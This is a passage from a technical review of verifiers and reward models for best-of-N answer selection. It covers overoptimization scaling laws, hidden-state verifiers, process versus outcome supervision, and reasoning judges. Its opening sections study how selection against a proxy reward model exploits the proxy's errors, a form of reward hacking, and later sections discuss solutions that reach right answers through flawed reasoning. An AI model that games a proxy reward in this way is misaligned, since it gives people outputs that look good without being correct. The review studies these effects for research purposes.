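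Cobbe and colleagues saw performance decline beyond 400 samples, which raises the question of whether a larger verifier can choose from more samples before performance drops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every candidate, so they used a 6B "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. A proxy picked the best of N answers from a 1.2B generator, and the gold model scored the pick.

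The average gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

R is the gold score, on a scale where the generator's average answer scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the generator's own. It grows so slowly with N that d is 1.1 at N = 8 and only 3.2 at N = 60,000. The coefficient α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β gives the rate at which further selection erodes it. The score peaks at d = α / 2β, where it equals α² / 4β. (A caption in the paper gives α / 2β as the maximum score itself, but the formula makes it the location of the maximum.)

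Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. Both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. β fell as proxies grew, and larger proxies gave better gold scores overall. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the proxy's unreliable scores on answers unlike those in its training data, and take the fall in β as a sign that larger models are more robust.

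A fall in β has little effect on the gold score at small N but a large effect at large N. The table shows the gold score for two hypothetical reward models, both with α = 1.

| N | d | Gold score with β = 0.20 | Gold score with β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.66 |

The first model peaks at about N = 1,400 and the second at about N = 180,000.

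The formula describes averages over many questions, and results on a single question can be erratic. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy selected the 1.2B generator's answer "A sponge" at N = 10, and the gold model scored it 0.48. At N = 100 the proxy selected a sentence about a tornado, which it scored 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored that sentence −0.34.

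More training data also improved gold scores, but α and β varied less regularly with data than with size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger proxies did not need much less data than smaller ones to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding. The 175B verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues, by contrast, needed fewer training problems than the 6B ones. Gao and colleagues also found that four passes over a set of comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better score.

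The 6B-parameter generator started from a higher gold score than the 1.2B one and gained less from selection. Both generators' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger generator did not overoptimize a given reward model any sooner.

These experiments all measure agreement with another reward model. If the gold model and the proxies share a weakness, such as scoring long answers too highly, selection can exploit it without lowering the gold score.

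### Later tests of the overoptimization results

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had no clean formula. Their gold model had 70B parameters, and their proxies had 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any N.

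This peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The curve explained 97–99% of the variation at all three sizes when labels were free of noise. For the 0.6B proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better when labels were noisy. In either case, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by 40%, and then doubling the data raises it by less than 3%.

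The paper also derives a theoretical bound. If quality varies among answers like independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL and p here is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum reproduces the early √KL growth that Gao and colleagues observed. The second sets a ceiling that more sampling cannot lift. K should therefore grow with ln M, and since K for best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, the useful number of candidates grows as a power of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues show that the same kind of curve fits at each proxy size, but they give no formula for how the peak changes with size.

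In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment with creative writing. They trained judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters on labels from a 32B gold model, then used each judge's preferences to train a generator rather than to select candidates. Among judges that answered without written reasoning, larger ones produced a better 4B generator, and the gains continued for judges bigger than 4B. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted the quality of the generator it trained, which is a reason not to rank judges of different sizes by such tests alone.

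### Very small verifiers that read the generator's activations

The verifiers so far take a candidate's text as input. As a language model writes, each of its layers also computes a long list of numbers at every token, called a hidden state or activations, which carries information about whether the answer is right. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averaged an 8B model's hidden states over each solution to a MATH problem and applied a linear classifier to the average. The classifier distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with about 80% accuracy, whichever layer the hidden states came from.

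Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, a paper from August 2026, built a verifier on this idea and called it a hidden-state reward model. The generator's own weights stay fixed. The verifier works in four steps:

1. It takes the generator's last-layer hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, which it recognizes by line breaks and similar marks.
2. It compresses each of these states to 256 numbers.
3. A two-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use, processes the sequence of steps.
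4. It averages the result over the steps and turns the average into one score.

The whole verifier has 2.1 million parameters for a 1.7B generator and about 3.4 million for a 14B one. To train it, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions per problem and labelled each as correct or incorrect by its final answer. The loss is the average of log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)) over all pairs of a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j to the same problem, where s is the verifier's score. This trains the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, without ranking the correct ones against each other.

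Li and Zhu compared a hidden-state verifier with two verifiers that read text. Each verifier chose among eight candidates from Qwen3 generators of four sizes on four mathematics benchmarks. The hidden-state verifier matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text verifier in 15 of the 16 combinations of generator size and benchmark. It nearly matched a 7B process reward model on GSM8K but trailed it on the harder benchmarks, most clearly on AIME, a high-school competition. With Llama generators, the hidden-state verifier beat the 55-million-parameter verifier by 3 to 8 points in all six settings.

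The comparison with the 7B model favors the small verifier because Li and Zhu trained the small verifier on some of each benchmark's own problems, such as the first 500 of the GSM8K test set, and tested it on the rest. They used the 7B model without further training. To test the small verifier without this advantage, they trained it on GSM8K or MATH-500 alone and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Its accuracy was still close to the 7B model's, but both were far below oracle accuracy, so neither was good at picking out the correct solutions.

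Simple heuristics that need no training did almost as well as the hidden-state verifier. Li and Zhu scored candidates by the probability the generator assigned to their tokens, by the generator's uncertainty while writing, and by length. The verifier beat the best heuristic in 12 of 16 combinations, tied in two and lost in two. It led by 0.6 points on average and by 2.4 at most. The heuristics had an unfair advantage, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each combination after seeing the results, and no single heuristic was best throughout.

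The number of parameters in such a verifier hardly matters. On GSM8K with the 1.7B generator, a version with 0.4 million parameters reached 85.8%, against 85.6% for the standard version with 2.1 million. The input matters much more. Li and Zhu trained a network of 2.6 million parameters from scratch on the text, and it reached 82.2%. Its area under the ROC curve within each problem was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A network that received only the last hidden state reached 86.1%, with an area of 0.69.

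A verifier that reads a 14B model's activations has only about 3.4 million parameters and takes little compute to run after generation, but its judgment depends on computation the generator has already done with all 14 billion parameters. Enlarging the generator therefore also improves the verifier's input, so the two sizes cannot be varied independently. The verifier also needs access to the generator's internals, which companies that sell a model only through an API usually do not provide.

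Small verifiers of this kind need little training data. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) found that a simple verifier that reads hidden states stopped improving at 224 training problems with 64 solutions each. Li and Zhu's verifier kept improving on GSM8K, but only from 83.4% with 25 problems to 86.2% with 500.

### What else changed along with size

In most of these experiments, small and large verifiers differed in more than parameter count, including in the source of their training solutions. Cobbe and colleagues and Liu, Bubeck and colleagues normally trained each verifier on the output of the generator it would later judge, so changing the generator also changed the verifier's training data. In TinyGSM's one check of how much this matters, a 350M verifier trained on the 350M generator's solutions reached 78.1% when it judged the 1.3B generator, compared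 with 78.3% for a 350M verifier trained for that generator. This check covers only one pairing within one model family, and a verifier might transfer less well to a generator with a different style.

The verifiers' starting weights differ too. Cobbe and colleagues usually started a verifier from the weights of its own generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original language model. A verifier of a different size cannot start from its generator's weights, so pairings of different sizes may have had a small disadvantage separate from any effect of size itself.

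Training settings are harder to separate from size. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Cobbe and colleagues lowered it for larger generators but list a single rate for all verifiers. They searched a wide range around their settings and found no significant improvement, but they do not report repeating the search at each size. Raychev and colleagues also used one learning rate for all their judges that don't write out their reasoning. If a single rate suits small models better than large ones, the measured benefit of size will be too low.

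*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared two ways of turning a model that reads images and text into a judge. A linear readout of the model's hidden states kept improving as the model grew. Fine-tuning the whole model caught up with the readout on one benchmark only at 8B parameters and above, and was still behind on another at 32B. The 32B fine-tuning run stopped at step 150 of a planned 400, so its result may be due to the shortened training rather than the model's size.

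The amount of data can also be confounded with the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest training set covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Their curve therefore shows the joint effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts. A proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons from a handful of prompts might learn much less.

Yue and Qu controlled for several of these factors by fixing the set of candidates before comparing selection methods, testing every combination of three similar-sized models as generator and verifier, and training each verifier three times with different random seeds. The main comparisons of generator and verifier size lack such controls and almost all use school arithmetic, so their rankings may not hold for harder mathematics or for code.

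## Training experiments on process and outcome supervision

Developers can train a verifier on step labels or outcome labels. Step labels cost much more, and since 2022 researchers have tested whether they are worth the extra cost. The results vary with problem difficulty, the subject and the source of the step labels.

### Similar results on grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained outcome and process reward models from a 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on GSM8K. For the outcome model, they sampled 96 solutions to each training problem and labelled them by final answer. For the process model, human annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers then used each reward model to choose an answer from 96 new solutions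 to each test problem by score-weighted voting.

The final answer was wrong on 22.3% of problems with majority voting, 14.8% with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model. The two reward models differ by about nine of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance.

Human raters also checked the reasoning in selected solutions with correct answers. They found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the solutions selected by majority voting, 4.4% of those selected by the outcome model and 3.5% of those selected by the process model. These figures are averages over raters, who often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters found lowers the rates to 0.6% for the outcome model and 0.5% for the process model, while counting any mistake that either rater found raises them to 8.3% and 6.5%.

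The outcome model seems to have learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

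The process model started from the outcome model's weights, so it had both outcome and process training. The experiment therefore shows that training an outcome model further on a small number of step labels changed little. It doesn't show how well a verifier would do with step labels alone, or with many more of them.

### Two experiments on competition mathematics

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. They ran one experiment with large models and human labels, and another with small models and labels from a large model.

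The large models were versions of GPT-4. Human annotators labelled the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels and has become the standard source of human step labels. Annotators mostly saw "convincing" solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best process model at the time. The process model had misjudged at least one step in each, so labels on these solutions were especially informative.

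With up to 1,860 candidates per problem, the outcome model did slightly better than majority voting. The process model did much better than both, and its lead grew with N. Lightman and colleagues also tested selection among 100 candidates on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 had not seen in training. The process model chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

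These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers trained on different solutions. The outcome model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as PRM800K contains. It could not just use PRM800K, because only 14% of the solutions there end in a correct answer. The process model's lead could therefore come from the step labels, human judgment or the choice of solutions.

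Lightman and colleagues removed these differences in the small experiment. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator, then trained verifiers on the same solutions with three kinds of label. The large process model supplied two of the three kinds, in place of human annotators.

| Label | How a solution gets it | What it reveals about an incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
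| Step labels | the large process model judges each step up to the first mistake | where the first mistake is |
| Outcome label from the large model | correct only if the large process model accepts every step | that there is a mistake |
| Outcome label from the answer | a program compares the final answer with the reference | that the final answer is wrong |

Each verifier picked the best of 500 solutions. Step labels gave the highest accuracy at every size of training set. Outcome labels from the large model worked noticeably better than labels based on the final answer.

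The gap between the two kinds of outcome label comes from lucky solutions, which reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. A model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. Because 12 is the right answer, a final-answer label marks this solution as correct.

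The gap between step labels and the large model's outcome labels arises because only the step labels show where the first mistake is. An outcome model has to infer from many examples which step made a solution wrong. This is especially difficult on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error somewhere and the label "incorrect" adds little information.

Stopping at the first mistake also means that process and outcome labels take human annotators a similar amount of work. Without an answer to check against, an annotator can tell that a solution is wrong only by finding a mistake, and then already knows where it is. But the process model never learns to judge the steps after a mistake, including steps that correct it.

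Lightman and colleagues believe their findings are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues. In their small experiment, a little process supervision gave about the same accuracy as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Process supervision gave higher accuracy when both verifiers were trained on the same number of solutions.

### Step labels from rollouts

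Few research groups can pay for 800,000 human labels, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts. A second model, the completer, writes eight continuations after each step of a solution, and a program checks their final answers. A hard label marks the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, while a soft label is the share of continuations that do. Wang and colleagues used hard labels from a 7B completer on about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions.

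The resulting process model beat an outcome model by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH, in tests with 256 candidates per problem from each of three generators. The paper suggests that step labels help more on MATH because its solutions have more steps. No human judged any step, so the improvement came entirely from checking more final answers.

However, a rollout label measures whether the completer can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. If a completer reaches the right answer 10% of the time after a given step, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and the hard label marks the step correct, is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The label is therefore mistaken 57% of the time if the step is wrong and the completer sometimes repairs it, and 43% of the time if the step is right but the rest of the problem is difficult.

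In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared sources of training labels for process reward models. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with a 72B language model as judge, then trained a 7B process model on each set of labels. They also trained two more, one on PRM800K and one on the public Math-Shepherd data.

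The team tested each model on best-of-8 selection, scored by final answers and averaged over seven benchmarks. They also used *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if any. A verifier has to find that exact step or recognize that the solution has no mistakes. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on flawless ones.

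| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | F1 for finding the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite order on the two tests. The model trained on human labels had the smallest dataset and was by far the best at detecting mistakes, but it was slightly worse at selecting responses than the model trained on rollouts. All four process models selected less accurately than majority voting, which reached 66.2%.

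Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that best-of-N selection is a biased test of process models because generators often reach right answers through flawed steps. A process model that overlooks the flaws gets full credit for picking such a solution, while a stricter one that rejects it gets no credit for doing so and may pick a wrong answer instead. Existing process models also often gave their lowest score to the final-answer step, which suggests that they had drifted towards judging outcomes.

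The good best-of-8 results from rollout labels are also unsurprising, because these labels estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer, which best-of-8 accuracy depends on. For a user who needs only the answer, noise in the step labels may therefore do less harm than one would expect from the F1 scores.

To reduce the noise, the Qwen team kept only solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first mistake, which left about 40% of the data. On *ProcessBench*, a model trained on this subset clearly beat one trained on all the rollout labels and matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better after filtering.

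### Four verifier types beyond mathematics

Lee and colleagues published the widest comparison in October 2025 and later revised it. They trained all four types of verifier, starting from the same language models.

The mathematics experiments used PRM800K and models of 1.5B and 7B parameters. A solution was labelled correct only if annotators had accepted every step, so the outcome models were not trained to accept solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps. When choosing among 16 candidates on GSM8K and MATH, the discriminative process model beat the discriminative outcome model, which did worse than majority voting at 1.5B. The process model's advantage agrees with Lightman and colleagues' small experiment, in which the location of the mistake was useful by itself. Both generative models beat both discriminative ones, and the generative outcome model did slightly better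 than the generative process model.

For other subjects, Lee and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 domains including law, health, history and engineering. The training data had 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions. Outcome labels came from final answers, and a 70B language model labeled the steps. The table gives the accuracy of 14B verifiers choosing among 16 candidates from each of five generators.

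| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

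The generative outcome model was best with every generator, by 2.0 to 5.0 points. The two discriminative models performed almost equally, so step labels did not help here. The overall pattern also held with two 8B models as the starting point.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the generative process model is not competitive. This is clearest with few candidates. With four, it was the weakest verifier for all five generators. With 16, its average over the five generators was within 0.2 points of those of the two discriminative models, and it beat both on solutions from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. Its average was still 3.7 points below that of the generative outcome model.

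The generative outcome model also did best on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative models did much better than the discriminative ones. The generative process model matched the generative outcome model there for one of the two generators. When Lee and colleagues trained verifiers on a single MMLU-Pro domain instead of all 14, the discriminative models became much less accurate, while the generative ones changed little. They infer that generative verifiers need less training data.

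### Why process models lost their lead

Lee and colleagues tested three explanations for the weakness of process models outside mathematics: recovery from early mistakes, errors in the step labels, and the loss of long solutions from the training data.

Modern generators sometimes correct their own mistakes. But a process model trained only on steps up to the first mistake learns to reject any solution that contains a wrong step. Lee and colleagues tested verifiers on the *ProcessBench* solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer (15.3% of the set), and counted a verifier as correct if it accepted them. Process models did particularly badly, and the 7B versions did worse than the 1.5B ones, whereas outcome models improved with size.

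Outcome models could have passed this test by memorizing answers to well-known problems. To check, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final answer. The outcome models' scores dropped sharply, and dropped further for the 7B models than for the 1.5B ones, so the models were using the reasoning.

The 15.3% are the 521 solutions that *ProcessBench* lists as having a correct answer but flawed reasoning. Some correct their mistake and others reach the right answer by luck, but this test doesn't distinguish between them. If a process model rejects a lucky solution, the test counts that as an error even though the model has found a real flaw.

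To study label errors, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The discriminative process model deteriorated quickly, while the generative process model held up well. They then relabelled the MMLU-Pro steps with a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which replaced 60% of the labels. With 16 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6% for the discriminative process model and from 64.3% to 64.8% for the generative process model. The generative outcome model reached 70.0%, so either label errors explain only a small part of its lead or the new labels also had many errors.

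The third explanation is that consensus filtering is more likely to remove checks of long solutions. For a generative process model, a written check stays in the training data only if every verdict up to the first mistake matches the labels. If each verdict matches 95% of the time, a check of four steps is kept with probability 0.81 and a check of 14 steps with probability 0.49.

On MMLU-Pro, filtering kept 51% of the checks for the outcome model and 28% for the process model. In engineering, where solutions are long, it kept only 13.5% for the process model. The process model therefore trained on less data, and on shorter solutions than it would face in the test. Lee and colleagues measured this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average change in length needed to make the training lengths match the test lengths. The distance was 3.1 steps for the generative process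 model and 0.5 for the generative outcome model. Across the 14 domains, the process model gained less over majority voting where the mismatch was larger (correlation −0.63).

If this were the main cause, a looser filter should have helped. Lee and colleagues tried one that let 46% of checks through and reduced the mismatch to 2.0 steps, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Filtering may still matter, since the looser filter only partly removed the mismatch, but the evidence for it is mostly the correlation.

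### Errors that accumulate over steps

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why process models should do worse on long solutions. They write the probability that a solution is correct as a product u₁u₂…u_T, where T is the number of steps and uₜ is the probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are. A process model estimates each uₜ and multiplies the estimates to get the solution's score. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in the log of the score, Δ, is the sum of the errors in the logs of the step estimates.

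The proof assumes that random step errors have an average variance of at least σ². Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and closer ones can offset each other only to a limited degree, with a covariance no lower than −ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances. The variances add up to at least σ²T. At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, so the covariances can subtract at most 2kρT. The expected squared error is therefore

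E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

which grows in proportion to length as long as σ² exceeds 2kρ. For a generative process model, randomness in the written check adds a further term τ² inside the brackets. With independent step errors of standard deviation 0.1, the typical error in the log score is 0.2 for four steps and 0.4 for 16. The score itself is then typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for the short solution and 1.5 for the long one.

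Lee and colleagues prove that the error for outcome models has an upper limit that does not depend on length. They assume that the variance of an outcome model's error is bounded regardless of length, and the limit follows almost directly from this. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why an outcome model would judge a 50-step solution as reliably as a 5-step one.

The theory also differs from the experiments. It assumes that a correct final step implies correct earlier steps, which rules out solutions that recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by luck. It multiplies step scores, while the main experiments used the minimum. It also concerns the error in a single score, whereas selection depends on how candidates rank, so if all the candidates for a problem had the same error, the choice would not change.

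The measurements partly support the theory. On MMLU-Pro, process models became much worse than outcome models at judging solutions as the number of steps rose. The generative process model gained less over majority voting in domains with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61). The correlation was only −0.06 for the discriminative process model, although the theorem applies to it too.

Lee and colleagues recommend discriminative process models for short solutions with clean step labels, and generative outcome models for long solutions or mixed subjects when the user has the extra compute they require. They used only supervised training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They did not try reinforcement learning, full fine-tuning or verifiers with tools, any of which could change the ranking.

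### Checking a summary of a long solution

A process model would face fewer of these difficulties if it didn't have to read every false start. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) built an outcome-based process verifier. A language model first condenses a long solution into the steps that lead to its final answer, leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned attempts. The verifier then checks this summary step by step, explains its judgment and gives the position of the first mistake or reports that there is none.

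Shorter solutions also made human labels affordable. Wu and colleagues had their 32B verifier check each summary several times, then sent mainly the summaries with the most inconsistent verdicts to experts, who labelled over 40,000 in total. In the final stage of training, reinforcement learning gave the verifier a reward of −1 if it was wrong about whether a summary contained a mistake. Otherwise the reward was λ^d, where λ is between 0 and 1 and d is the distance in steps between the mistake it reported and the true one, so the verifier still received partial reward for reporting a nearby step.

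Wu and colleagues tested selection on the 2025 AIME, with eight candidates per problem, each checked 16 times. Best-of-8 beat majority voting for five of seven generators. Weighting each candidate's vote by the share of checks it passed beat majority voting for all seven, by 1.6 to 7.8 points. With 64 candidates, each checked 64 times, weighted voting reached 73.3% for a 32B generator, 6.7 points above majority voting, while best-of-N gradually fell back towards majority voting.

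The AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Wu and colleagues also did not compare their verifier with an outcome model trained on similar data. Their results show that a process verifier can be useful on long solutions, but they do not show that training on step labels made it better than training on outcomes would have.

Summaries can cause a verifier to flag correct solutions. Wu and colleagues ran the verifier on 674,000 published solutions whose final answers had already passed a check, and it flagged 8% of them. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed with the verifier on 44. Two of the six false alarms came from summaries that left gaps in sound reasoning.

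### Whether step labels are statistically necessary

Step labels contain more information than outcome labels, but a learner might be able to reconstruct the missing information. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies whether this is possible in reinforcement learning. In its setting, an old policy has produced n sequences of H steps. Every step has a reward, but the learner sees only the total for each sequence. It searches a set of possible reward functions for the one whose sums of step rewards best match the observed totals.

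They prove that the learned function estimates the value of a new policy with an error of at most the order of

H^(3/2) √(C log(|R| / δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of possible reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one take a particular action in a particular state. Methods that see every step's reward also need an amount of data that grows with C. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

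Errors on different steps can cancel in the total and so go unnoticed. The proof gets a much better result than this might suggest, because it relies on different sequences passing through the same state. If the errors before that state varied from one sequence to another, the later steps could not cancel all of them, and some error would remain in the totals.

The theorem is less useful for language models because the state is usually all the text written so far, so two solutions that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note, in discussing a related training method, that C then becomes essentially the ratio for whole sequences, which can be exponentially larger. Because of the factor H^(3/2), keeping the same guarantee with ten times as many steps also requires a thousand times as much data. The theorem weakens the claim that step labels are always necessary,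 but it is compatible with experiments in which step labels help a verifier learn from a limited number of solutions.

Jia and colleagues also analyze rollout labels, whose soft version estimates the chance of reaching the right answer after a step. They prove that using this chance as the reward for each step can lead reinforcement learning to a poor policy, while using the step's advantage leads to the best one. The advantage is how much better the step is than the policy's average choice at that point. This problem arises when training a generator and need not affect best-of-N selection, which only ranks finished solutions.

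### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Lee and colleagues scored selection by final answers. Supporters of process supervision can object that this ignores one of the main reasons for checking steps, which is that students reading a solution and researchers building on a proof need the reasoning to be sound.

The objection matters most on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, human experts found wrong steps in 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems. The rate can be much lower with a stronger generator and a different mix of problems. Wu and colleagues checked 674,000 published solutions written by a version of DeepSeek-R1 and estimate, from the expert review of flagged solutions, that at least 7% have flawed reasoning.

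There is little direct evidence that process models select sound reasoning more often than outcome models do. Among these groups, only Uesato and colleagues had people grade the reasoning in the solutions each kind of verifier selected. They found no clear difference, but they used GSM8K, where solutions rarely reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The Qwen team showed that human step labels are much better than labels from rollouts for training a model to find mistakes, but did not include an outcome model in that comparison. A decisive test would be to train both kinds of verifier on the same solutions and have experts grade the reasoning each one selects on olympiad problems.

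A single label for a whole solution can also teach a verifier to reject solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, if whoever assigns the label has read the reasoning, as in Lightman and colleagues' small experiment and Lee and colleagues' work on PRM800K. Rollout labels apply to individual steps, but they mark a wrong step as correct whenever the completer still reaches the right answer. Whether labels come from reading the reasoning or from checking answers may therefore matter more for catching bad reasoning than whether they apply to steps or whole solutions.

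## Training experiments on reasoning length and training cost

Verifiers can also differ in how much reasoning they learn to write before giving a verdict. Training a verifier to reason at length takes a lot of compute, because in reinforcement learning it writes many complete checks for every update to its weights. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model, longer reasoning and a more thorough training method.

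### Written checks and direct verdicts

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared discriminative verifiers with two kinds of generative verifier, one that answered "Yes" or "No" directly and one that wrote out a check first. They trained all three kinds on GSM8K, starting from Gemma models with 2B, 7B and 9B parameters, and had them choose among the same solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Verifiers that answered with a word did about as well as discriminative verifiers, which give a number, or slightly better. Verifiers that wrote a check before answering did much better. The generator alone solved 73% of GSM8K problems, and selecting with the 9B written-check verifier raised this to 93.4%. On MATH, which was not in the training data, this verifier needed 6.4 times fewer candidates to match the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 accuracy. All three kinds of verifier improved with size, and the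 written-check verifier was best at every size.

Averaging several checks also improved accuracy at all three sizes. Averaging two sampled checks was more accurate than using a single check generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and accuracy kept improving with more checks, up to 32.

The trained Gemma verifiers also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro used as a judge, although Gemini had written the checks they were trained on. Gemini was given a solution with the right final answer when it wrote those checks. The written-check verifiers were therefore trained on explanations of what was wrong with a solution, while the other two kinds were trained only on whether it was wrong. Some of their advantage over the other two kinds may come from this richer training data rather than from reasoning at test time.

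### Thinking budgets from 7B to 32B

Later verifiers start from reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens of trial and error before answering. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains verifiers to compare two responses and name the better one. It starts with models that learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, then applies reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

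The paper tests 7B, 14B and 32B versions on RewardBench, a set of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy rose with the thinking budget at all three sizes. But the budget applied only at test time, so the low-budget scores come from interrupting a model that had learned to reason at length. A model trained to reason briefly might score higher with the same number of tokens.

A second comparison avoids this problem by using "direct" judges, which have the same starting models and training data but give a verdict without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

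| Category | 7B direct | 7B reasoning | 32B direct | 32B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Difficult chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Thinking first helped mainly in the reasoning category and lowered accuracy in some of the others. In the reasoning category, accuracy rose more for the 7B judge (10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for the 32B judge), but the 32B judge's errors fell by a larger share (81%, compared with 51%). Which size seems to benefit more depends on the measure, because the larger model is already close to 100% and has fewer points to gain.

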